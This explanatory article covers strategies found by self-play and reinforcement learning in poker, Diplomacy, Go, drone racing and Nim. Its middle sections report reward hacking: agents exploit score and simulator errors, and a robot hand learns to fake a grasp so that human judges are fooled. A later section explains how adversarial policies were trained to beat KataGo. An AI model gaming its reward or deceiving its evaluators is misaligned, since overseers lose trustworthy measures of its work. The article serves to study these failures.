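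The full game has about 10^161 decision points, too many to store in a table, so Brown and Sandholm simplified it by allowing only certain bet sizes and grouping similar hands. This reduced the 2.4 billion possibilities in the last betting round to 1.25 million groups. During play, Libratus computed a more detailed strategy for the later rounds. The Pittsburgh supercomputing centre reports in *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017) that the program used the centre's Bridges system to develop its strategy and to play.

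Simulated play can thus produce strategies that surprise experts even when no neural network is involved. A network matters when there are too many different situations to store in a table and nobody knows how to group them. A poker programmer can safely treat a king-high flush and a queen-high flush as nearly the same hand, but there is no comparable rule for grouping Go positions, so AlphaGo's networks had to learn from examples which positions are alike.

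Libratus could discover only bet sizes on its list. Brown and Sandholm chose most of these sizes based on what earlier top poker programs had commonly bet. If the very large bets came from those programs, the new development in 2017 was that professionals lost to them.

Brown says that the professionals left the match intending to overbet more, and that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker. His account is plausible, but he developed the program, and professionals could also have learned to overbet from the commercial poker programs they now train with. The winning margin doesn't show how much the overbets contributed. Brown and Sandholm could have measured this by removing the largest bets from the list, computing a new strategy and playing the two versions against each other.

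### Fleets for Germany

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can approach a strategy that no opponent beats on average. This guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate. In Diplomacy, for example, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win, which is hardly possible without help. In Gunboat, or no-press, Diplomacy, players may not talk, so they have to infer from each other's moves who is willing to cooperate.

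In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested four programs from Meta in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. One program, DORA, had learned entirely by self-play. It did well against copies of itself but came 32nd of 43 players in the tournament. It had learned habits for cooperating that people did not share.

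Diplodocus, the main subject of the paper, had learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. It favours actions with a high value of

$$Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$$

where Q(a) is the expected score, τ(a) is the probability that an imitation policy gives the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose one action half the time and another once in 10,000 times. The unusual action comes out ahead if its expected score is higher by at least λ × log 5,000, or about 8.5λ. Scores run from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the unusual action would need an extra 0.85, which is almost impossible, but with λ = 0.0001 it needs less than 0.001.

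Diplodocus used both kinds of setting. When planning a turn, it modelled players as varying in how closely they followed human habits, with λ as high as 0.1. After the first turn, it chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001. This let it predict fairly human behaviour from others while choosing actions that people almost never choose. An unusual action still had to gain some probability during training, because the program considered only the 30 or so actions its policy network rated most likely.

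Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped Meta develop Diplodocus, a later Diplomacy program, told Dharna and colleagues about two of its strategies. People usually play Germany with armies, but Diplodocus built fleets early and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking Germany's western border. It worked very well, Zijlstra says, because most French players did not see a German navy as a threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position.

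Two versions of Diplodocus played in the tournament. Diplodocus-High, trained under a stronger penalty, ranked first with an average score of 27%, and Diplodocus-Low ranked third with 26%. An average player would score about 14%. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error, about four percentage points, are too wide to show that either version was better than the best humans.

They also asked three experts to judge games without knowing which program had played. Two rated Diplodocus-Low exceptional or very strong. The third called it very weak, having noticed it abandon its own position for "questionable adventures" that sometimes worked but generally failed. The experts saw different games, only seven from each program, so all three may have been right about the games they saw. Nobody has published a count of how often giving up the homeland succeeded, and Zijlstra's example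 could be one of the exceptions.

Even a count would be valid only for a while. The German navy succeeded partly because French players underestimated it, and those players may attack more often once they know the plan. The fifth-line shoulder hit is less vulnerable to this, because a good move in Go remains good against an opponent who understands it.

Zijlstra has adopted some of Diplodocus's ideas, such as heading for safe regions when under attack instead of defending home centres. That worked well enough to match the program for much of one tournament. But Zijlstra still avoids the full German opening and dislikes the thought of throwing away a promising game, even though doing so might improve the average result.

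### Winning without a new strategy

The agent that Matej Straka and others trained for Generals.io, a game with hidden armies, has a much clearer record against people. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports 199 wins and 70 losses against the two highest-ranked humans. By 20 September 2026, the agent had won 221 and lost 85, according to Straka and colleagues. After 260 billion steps of self-play, it also won 82% of 1,147 rated games over two months and came first in all ten weekly rankings.

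It is harder to say what was new about its play. Its "ability to flow army in complex situations" was phenomenal, according to EklipZ, who wrote the strongest conventional program for the game. This is praise for doing a familiar thing exceptionally well, and neither account describes a strategy that people had never used.

The agent may be strong partly because it guesses well about what it cannot see. Straka and colleagues found a component of the network whose activity tracks the opponent's hidden base. After the two sides had met but before the base was visible, this component pointed to the right 3 × 3 block of the board, or one next to it, on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for a random guess. They note that this does not prove the network uses the information to choose its moves.

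The games may still contain a new strategy. All the replays are public, and researchers could apply the tests of rarity and advantage to them using Straka's earlier imitation policy. Until someone does, the agent's record is evidence only that it plays well.

### Rediscovering extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, a much simpler game, researchers recognised a strategy at once because people had already found it. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under one common set of payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is always better in a single round, but when the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

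In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can exploit this to extort the other. In one version, the extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

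With these numbers, the extortioner's average gain above 1 point is three times the opponent's. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it 1.91 points per round and gives the extortioner 3.73. An opponent that learns only to increase its own reward will therefore tend to cooperate despite the unequal payoffs.

Dharna and colleagues describe how a learning method called M-FOS found extortion in 2022 without being given Press and Dyson's result. Most methods treat the opponent as fixed, but M-FOS rewards an agent for the effect its behaviour has on how the opponent learns. LOLA, an earlier method with a similar aim, had found tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

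People already knew both strategies, so neither passes the strict test of rarity, but both are good evidence about how agents discover strategies. The agents could not have copied them from human examples, and theorists had already proved that extortion works, whereas no such proof is available for a strategy that is new to everybody.

Dharna and colleagues argue that M-FOS could have found extortion before humans did if the timing had been slightly different. Someone would still have had to notice the behaviour, however. A researcher who had never heard of extortion might have thought that an agent that usually cooperates and sometimes defects had not finished learning.

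### Do the new strategies look too risky?

Dharna and colleagues say that the poker and Diplomacy programs both play in ways that seem "uncomfortably risky" to experts. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, while people also try to avoid the worst outcomes.

Suppose a cautious plan in Diplomacy always scores 20%, while a bold one scores 45% in half the games and nothing in the rest. The bold plan averages 22.5%, so training will favour it, but a player who wants consistent results can reasonably choose the cautious one.

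A greater tolerance for risk cannot explain move 37. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so the move with the highest chance of winning is also the safest. If that move looks risky, people have misjudged the odds. Libratus's overbets in poker probably reflect both risk tolerance and human misjudgment, since they make results swing more but also do better on average than professionals had believed.

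There are also clear exceptions. Because of TD-Gammon, experts gave up a bold opening for a safer one. One of the expert judges described Diplodocus-High, the top-ranked player in the Diplomacy tournament, as "practical" and "boring". Straka's first Generals.io agent reached the top 100 with an all-out attack, but players who knew how to defend could beat it, so the people who thought the strategy too risky were right.

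The pattern may come largely from which stories people choose to tell. *AI Finds A Way* is a collection of surprises, and a safe move that wins slightly more often than the usual one would hardly count as a surprise. Failed gambles tend to be left out too, because a strange move that loses looks like an ordinary mistake. If Diplodocus abandoned its homeland in ten games and lost seven of them, the other three would still make remarkable stories.

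One well-tested case is enough to show that machines can find new strategies, so this kind of selection weakens that claim less. The change in backgammon openings comes closest to such a case, because players who had no part in the training tried the idea and won with it. Selection weakens claims about how often machines find new strategies, or what those strategies have in common, much more. To answer those questions, researchers would have to collect every move that people would rarely make, including the ones that lost, and measure how each compares with the usual choice.

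## Strategies that exploit errors in the simulator or the score

In backgammon, Go and poker, a simulator can apply the exact rules that people play by, and the result of the game is a reliable score. For most other problems, someone has to write an approximate simulator, an approximate score or both. The same training that finds good new strategies then also finds strategies that exploit errors in the simulator or the score.

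Reinforcement learning can produce strategies that exploit errors because training makes any manoeuvre that earns extra points more likely, whether it was brilliant or triggered a fault in the scoring program. People rule out many such tricks without thinking because they know what the game is about. Training can use that knowledge only if someone has written it into the score or the simulator.

*Reward hacking* means gaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues distinguish two causes: the score may fail to measure the goal, or the simulator may permit something that the real world or the intended game does not. Researchers usually fix the first by changing what they reward and the second by repairing the simulator. (Self-play can also leave serious errors in a program when both the rules and the score are exact, but those have other causes.)

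### When the score misses the goal

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players try to finish ahead of the other boats. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and in 2016 researchers used those points as the reward for a learning agent. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. Circling could earn points for as long as the game ran, because the targets kept reappearing, while one trip round the course passes a limited number of targets. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a track without a lagoon, so designers can't judge a score without looking at the environment.

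Researchers use indirect scores like this because, as in Generals.io, an untrained agent almost never achieves the real goal. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in *StarCraft II* where a separate agent controls each unit, rewarded damage to the enemy. When enemy units had shields that recharge, the agents learned to wear a shield down, let it recharge and attack it again instead of killing the unit. If an enemy has 50 shield points and 100 hit points, killing it outright earns 150 points, while stripping its shield four times earns 200 and leaves it alive to be attacked for more.

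### When the simulator permits too much

Rewarding only the real goal does not solve the problem if the simulator has a loophole. In other experiments with the same StarCraft battles, researchers left out the intermediate rewards. The results kept improving, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them, so that StarCraft's own computer player took over and fought quite competently. The researchers had to change what happened at the boundary.

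An agent can find more errors to exploit when the simulator is itself a neural network trained on examples. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what happens next in the video game Doom, and then trained an agent entirely inside those predictions. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting and sometimes made a fireball disappear as it formed, neither of which works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such an agent usually reaches situations unlike the network's training examples, where the predictions are wrong.

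### Hide-and-seek

In an experiment at the AI company OpenAI, the same training produced both sensible strategies and simulator exploits. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of one to three agents that learned to play hide-and-seek by self-play. The arena contained randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects in front of them and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

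Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
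| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and shelter behind them |
| About 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

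Each successful strategy changed what the other team had to learn. A ramp is useless to the seekers until the hiders build shelters, and then it becomes very useful. Variety in the arena also mattered. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each team, only two stages of strategy appeared.

The researchers had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. The seekers then learned to move around while standing on boxes, which the researchers called box surfing. This worked because the researchers had programmed agents to move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. If an agent stands on a box and holds on to it, the force moves them both. A person standing on a real box can push only against the box, so the push and the reaction cancel out and the box stays where it is.

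Packt Hub repeats OpenAI's list of other exploits. Hiders forced ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the arena, hiders occasionally picked up a box and ran away with it forever.

Not every surprising strategy is an exploit. In one variant of the game, the seekers earned reward by collecting food, and the hiders lost as much as the seekers gained. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The strategy completely surprised the researchers, but the basic plan does not rely on impossible physics. It counts as a discovery if the designers wanted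 any plan that protects the food, but as reward hacking if they specifically wanted a fort.

### From the simulator to the world

The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when behaviour learned in a simulator is used in the world. Even small, random errors in the simulator can cause it, because training selects the strategies that benefit from them. Imagine a thousand strategies that would all score 50 in the world, and a simulator that misjudges each one by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5. The strategy that looks best will score about 66 in the simulator and 50 in the world. With a million strategies, the best-looking one will score about 74, and still 50 in the world. A more thorough search therefore makes the disappointment worse, although the simulator is no less accurate. (Real strategies differ in quality and similar ones share errors, so the numbers are only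 illustrative.)

The main remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means varying the simulator's physics at random during training. The program repeatedly draws new values ξ for properties such as mass, friction and motor strength, and training maximises the average result:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[R(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

Here R(π,ξ) is the total reward that the policy π earns under the physics ξ. A trick that works at only one exact level of friction adds little to this average. Researchers hope the real world will behave like one more variation of the physics.

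*GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. One trained with fixed physics, and the other trained while the program changed the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% every ten episodes. The second policy scored lower during training (398 points against 428) but higher in 1,000 test episodes with varied physics (643 against 440). Those tests also ran in a simulator, so they show only that the policy coped with variations its designers had thought of.

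Randomising the simulator's physics usually makes the policy slower. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that more randomisation makes a policy more robust but also more cautious, because it has to allow for physics that it may never meet. Choosing the ranges to randomise over often takes careful tuning and a lot of human effort, according to *Point Bridge* (2026). *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) explains that newer methods use real-world data to adjust the ranges during training.

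Randomisation offers only weak guarantees. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a proof that drawing evenly from N candidate simulators keeps the gap below a bound that grows as N³ log N. Going from 10 candidates to 20 raises that bound about tenfold, though the actual gap may be far smaller. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which the trained policy breaks a safety limit in the real world even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to it. Roughly, the most rewarding action is just within the limit in every simulator but just over it in reality.

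### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing shows that behaviour learned in a simulator can work on real drones at the limits of their hardware. Pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates while wearing headsets that show video from the drone's camera. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that a learned policy beat three champions in time trials in Zurich in June 2022, but the policy relied on a motion-capture system that measured the drone's position almost perfectly.

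Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, removed that advantage. Their system, Swift, raced the same three pilots using only sensors and computers on the drone. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise.

Swift's policy network trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. It was rewarded for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view, and penalised for crashing. Kaufmann and colleagues then flew this first policy on the real track for about 50 seconds and measured how the drone's motion, and its estimates of its own position, differed from the simulation. They added those errors to the simulator, rather than randomising the drone's physics, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

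In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, a policy trained with randomised physics could not complete a single lap, while Swift's could. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge this comparison is not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. Giving the other methods the same data on position errors improved their results, but only Swift reliably finished the track.

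Against the pilots, Swift won 5 of 9 races with Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 with Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 with Marvin Schaepper. That is 15 out of 25, and an equally strong competitor would win at least that many about one time in five. The race times and the causes of its losses are stronger evidence of Swift's speed. It recorded the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time, and only two of its ten losses came from being slower, while the other eight came from collisions.

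It is less clear whether Swift found a new strategy. In the split S, where the drone flies through an upper gate and dives back through a lower one, Swift flew a tighter turn than the pilots. The pilots were faster at the start and end of the manoeuvre but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift's training optimises a longer stretch of the track, while people plan about one gate ahead. Part of Swift's lead came from faster reactions, not its route. It took off 120 milliseconds sooner on average, and it reacts in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. The tight turn transferred from simulation to real flight, but it may be a familiar manoeuvre flown with better reflexes.

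A drone from Delft University of Technology then won an independently organised competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, report that it used a single camera and no motion capture, and flew two laps through eleven gates in 16.56 seconds. They relied on randomised physics, and for most of their policies they varied most properties by 40% or 50%. Their fastest policy used narrower ranges for several properties. Their most reliable policy used the widest ranges, took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88% of 43 flights. The two policies also had different rewards, so randomisation does not explain all of the difference in speed.

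The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout, but the organisers' results list no finishing time for any of the three in those races, or for the drone in the final. The times from the other heats are better evidence of speed. The best human time in the knockout was 19.14 seconds, about two and a half seconds slower than the drone's best.

The South Korean pilot Minchan Kim won the next contest between humans and drones, at the January 2026 championship in Abu Dhabi. His opponent, a drone from the local team TII Racing, had flown the fastest autonomous lap, in 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The best-of-nine match went to the last race, in which Bernama reports that the drone hit a gate and failed to recover. In Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة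 في أبوظبي*, a researcher from the losing team says that Kim could recover from a fall and the drone could not. Unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from a nearby drone can also disrupt its sensors. Swift could not recover from crashes in 2022 either, because its training did not include this.

### How to tell a discovery from an exploit

The easiest way to check a surprising strategy is to watch the winning runs. In the dungeon game NetHack, one agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, and it succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time. Replays showed that it never left the first level. It ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change appearance at random. When one looked like the Oracle, the scoring program counted the task as complete.

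People watching a system can mistake a good move for an error or a failure for success. Move 37 looked like an operator's mistake. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand was holding an object, and the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. It helps to check which events earned the reward as well as how the behaviour looks.

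Running the strategy in a second simulator, preferably one written by other people, exposes faults in the first one's code. The hide-and-seek trick of forcing ramps through walls would probably fail this check. Box surfing might pass, because it came from the rule for how agents move, which a researcher would likely copy into the new simulator. The check would also miss errors in the score, so the CoastRunners boat would still circle even if the water were simulated perfectly. A sound strategy may fail at first because the policy is too closely tuned to the old simulator, so the policy should get some retraining in the new one before anyone rejects the strategy.

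Varying the physics catches strategies that need one precise value, such as a ramp at exactly the right angle. A fast racing line also leaves little room for error, so the fair comparison is with how much the usual strategy loses under the same variations. Varying the physics can't reveal anything that every version of the simulator leaves out. Bahnam and colleagues varied the physics of their simulated drone by 30% in tests, and the simulated finishing times closely matched the real ones. The crash rates did not match, because the simulator did not accurately model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images.

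A real-world trial includes whatever the simulators omit, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers usually run only a few, under a narrow range of conditions. It also doesn't correct a bad score. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to configure a real electronic circuit, scoring candidates on producing a steady 25-kilohertz signal. The best circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about, because the search had produced a radio receiver that was amplifying signals from nearby computers.

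## Blind spots that self-play leaves

Go has exact rules and an undisputed score, so a Go program has no faulty simulator or reward to exploit. Even so, in 2022 KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, lost almost every game it played against an opponent that human beginners can beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how this opponent was built. It is an *adversarial policy*, meaning it was trained to find and exploit the errors of one particular system.

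Self-play leaves a program's errors uncorrected when its games against itself rarely reach the positions where the errors occur, or when neither copy of the program can exploit them.

### Training the attacker

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker much as KataGo was trained, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that would work against KataGo, even if they would not work against a good player. The researchers could get the network's output for any position, but they did not use its weights.

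The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so it first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to later versions as its win rate rose. KataGo's search then grew deeper in stages.

The first attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo uses, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without capturing them, and the attacker then passed and won. The attacker won this way in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% just before it lost.

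Wang and colleagues easily fixed this by barring KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program.

### A ring of stones

The new attacker first places a small group of stones in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds it, and by normal standards the small group is dead. KataGo's stones form a ring, and over the next hundred moves or so the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. If KataGo doesn't react in time, the attacker captures the whole ring.

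In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 90% before move 10. The attacker started its small group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most games with this attack, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

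| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations per move, and running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by about ten percentage points, but the attacker clearly still wins most games.

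More search helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker had also trained against deeper searches, and it learned to set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million simulations a move, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations. If the capture lies beyond the positions where the search stops, the search result includes the value network's error.

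To check that the ring itself was the problem, Wang and colleagues altered one or two stones to break the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards very differently. David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which fails on larger groups.

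Wu also says that such rings are normally very rare. To build one, the attacker has to give away most of the board, which a copy of KataGo would have no reason to do. If a ring did appear in self-play, the copy that could capture it would probably also rate it as safe, and so wouldn't attack it.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the online server KGS and ended up with a novice's rank. Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one GPU running for one day), or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

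### The same trap against other programs

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even top professionals almost never beat such programs, and the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the trap without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the project, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trap against several more programs.

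The trap is itself a strategy discovered by trial and error in a simulator. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. The trap is rare, gives a huge advantage against KataGo, and also works against other programs, but it is useless against people. Whether a strategy transfers therefore depends on the opponents.

The transfer between programs also affects how much weight KataGo's support for move 37 deserves. Programs trained separately by similar methods can evidently share a serious error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two judges who learned the game in different ways.

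### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. It won 47% of its games against a KataGo that used 4,096 simulations a move, again by capturing rings.

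In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair on later networks, after Wu had raised the share of special positions to a few tenths of a percent. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that it won 27% at 65,536 simulations.

A second attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions where KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones and then needed to recapture one. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. The attacker won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 simulations but did worse against deeper search.

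Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 simulations by capturing a longer and larger ring.

Their own repair used far more attacks. Starting from the 2022 network, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it had trained on, using 256 simulations. But the ninth attacker, trained after KataGo's last round, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network, won 81% at 512 simulations and only 4% at 4,096. The repair had made KataGo harder to beat when it searched, but hadn't removed the weakness.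 Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation overall as learning to defend, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from.

The third repair tested Wu's explanation. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, which might favour a local method of judging groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations a move. An attacker adapted to it won 78% of games against it at 65,536 simulations, again with rings. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 simulations. Convolution is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that faces only its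 own way of judging groups is under little pressure to learn another.

These attacks may not really be different from one another. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same experiments, one reader suggested that some of them only delayed the disaster until it was too far ahead for the program to see. KataGo's developer replied that two of the newer attacks still target ring-shaped groups. To a person the variants look much alike and are equally easy to avoid, but a KataGo trained against one variant still loses to the next.

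Tseng and colleagues revised their paper in January 2025, but the newest KataGo network in it is from May 2024, so their results don't settle how networks from 2025 and 2026 would fare against a newly trained attacker. An ordinary match against a strong human, such as Shin Jin-seo's with KataGo in 2026, wouldn't settle it either unless the human tried to build a ring.

### Nim, a game with a known solution

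In Go, nobody knows the best move in most positions, so researchers can find a program's blind spots only by beating it. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, studied the matchstick game Nim instead, where a short calculation gives every winning move. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2026.

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write each heap in binary, as a sum of 4s, 2s and 1s. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

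| Heap | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move is losing. Here the middle column has an odd number, so the player to move can win by making it even. The only way to do that is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5.

The rule works because any move changes exactly one heap, so if every column is even, the move turns at least one of them odd. From a position with an odd column, some move always makes all the columns even again. A player who makes such a move every turn always leaves even columns, and the empty board is one of those positions because it has no ones. Whether a column's count is even or odd is called its *parity*, and programmers call the calculation exclusive-or.

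Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five heaps (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters), six heaps and seven heaps. They tested whether its value network could tell winning positions from losing ones. Accuracy reached 90% with five heaps and a little over 60% with six, and stayed near 50% with seven.

The paper gives no baseline for these figures. The player to move is losing in only 384 of the 3,840 positions with five heaps. A network that always predicted a win for the player to move would also score 90%, so this score does not show that the program learned the rule. With seven heaps, the same constant answer would score about 94% on random positions. The program may have failed to learn even that the player to move is usually winning, because in about half the positions in its training games the player to move went on to lose.

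The program's moves are better evidence. With five heaps, the policy network chose winning moves much more often than chance, but with seven it was almost indistinguishable from a random player. The seven-heap game has three winning opening moves, and the program found none of them after more than 4 million simulations.

It had gaps on the small board too. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the 9. The policy network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Judging by the published percentages, the search spent one of its first 65,536 simulations on the winning move, and about nine of its first 4 million. The move's low prior probability delayed its discovery, much as it did with Lee Sedol's move 78. The value network probably misjudged the resulting position as well, because a good first evaluation would have brought the search back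 to the move.

### Why parity is hard to learn from examples

Suppose there are twenty heaps, each holding one counter or none, and the player to move wins if the total number of counters is odd. If one heap is hidden and is equally likely to hold a counter or be empty, that player's chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever the other nineteen heaps contain.

In Go, seeing most of the board is usually enough to judge roughly who is ahead. A network can start with crude features that predict the result slightly better than chance, and training then refines them. With parity, no feature based on only some of the heaps predicts anything, so training has nothing to refine until the network combines all the heaps correctly.

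Self-play makes this worse. Early games are full of mistakes, so many positions are labelled with the wrong result. Zhou and Riis cite earlier work in which a modest share of wrong labels left a network no better than chance at computing the parity of moderately long strings. Training also requires the search to be better than the network. If the value estimates are close to guesses, the search can improve little on the network until it can reach the end of the game.

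To separate the network's effect from that of the rest of the method, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored each five-heap position separately. The table's preferred moves were right about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. Under those rules, the best plan is to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. But that plan is far simpler than the best plan for Nim in every respect, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parity.

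The result has other limits. The networks were small, and the program ran only 50 to 100 simulations per move in training. Zhou and Riis also tested only one kind of network, which reads the heaps in order even though their order doesn't matter. They say they were not trying to prove that AlphaZero's method cannot master Nim. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) adds that the work does not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

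Zhou and Riis also distinguish a *champion*, which wins from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in every position. Self-play rewards a program for becoming a champion. In a game that starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, the first player wins by removing the heap of two, and every later move is forced. A champion needs to memorise one move, while an expert has to know whether the number of single counters is odd or even whenever the heap of two is still there.

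### A team of chess players

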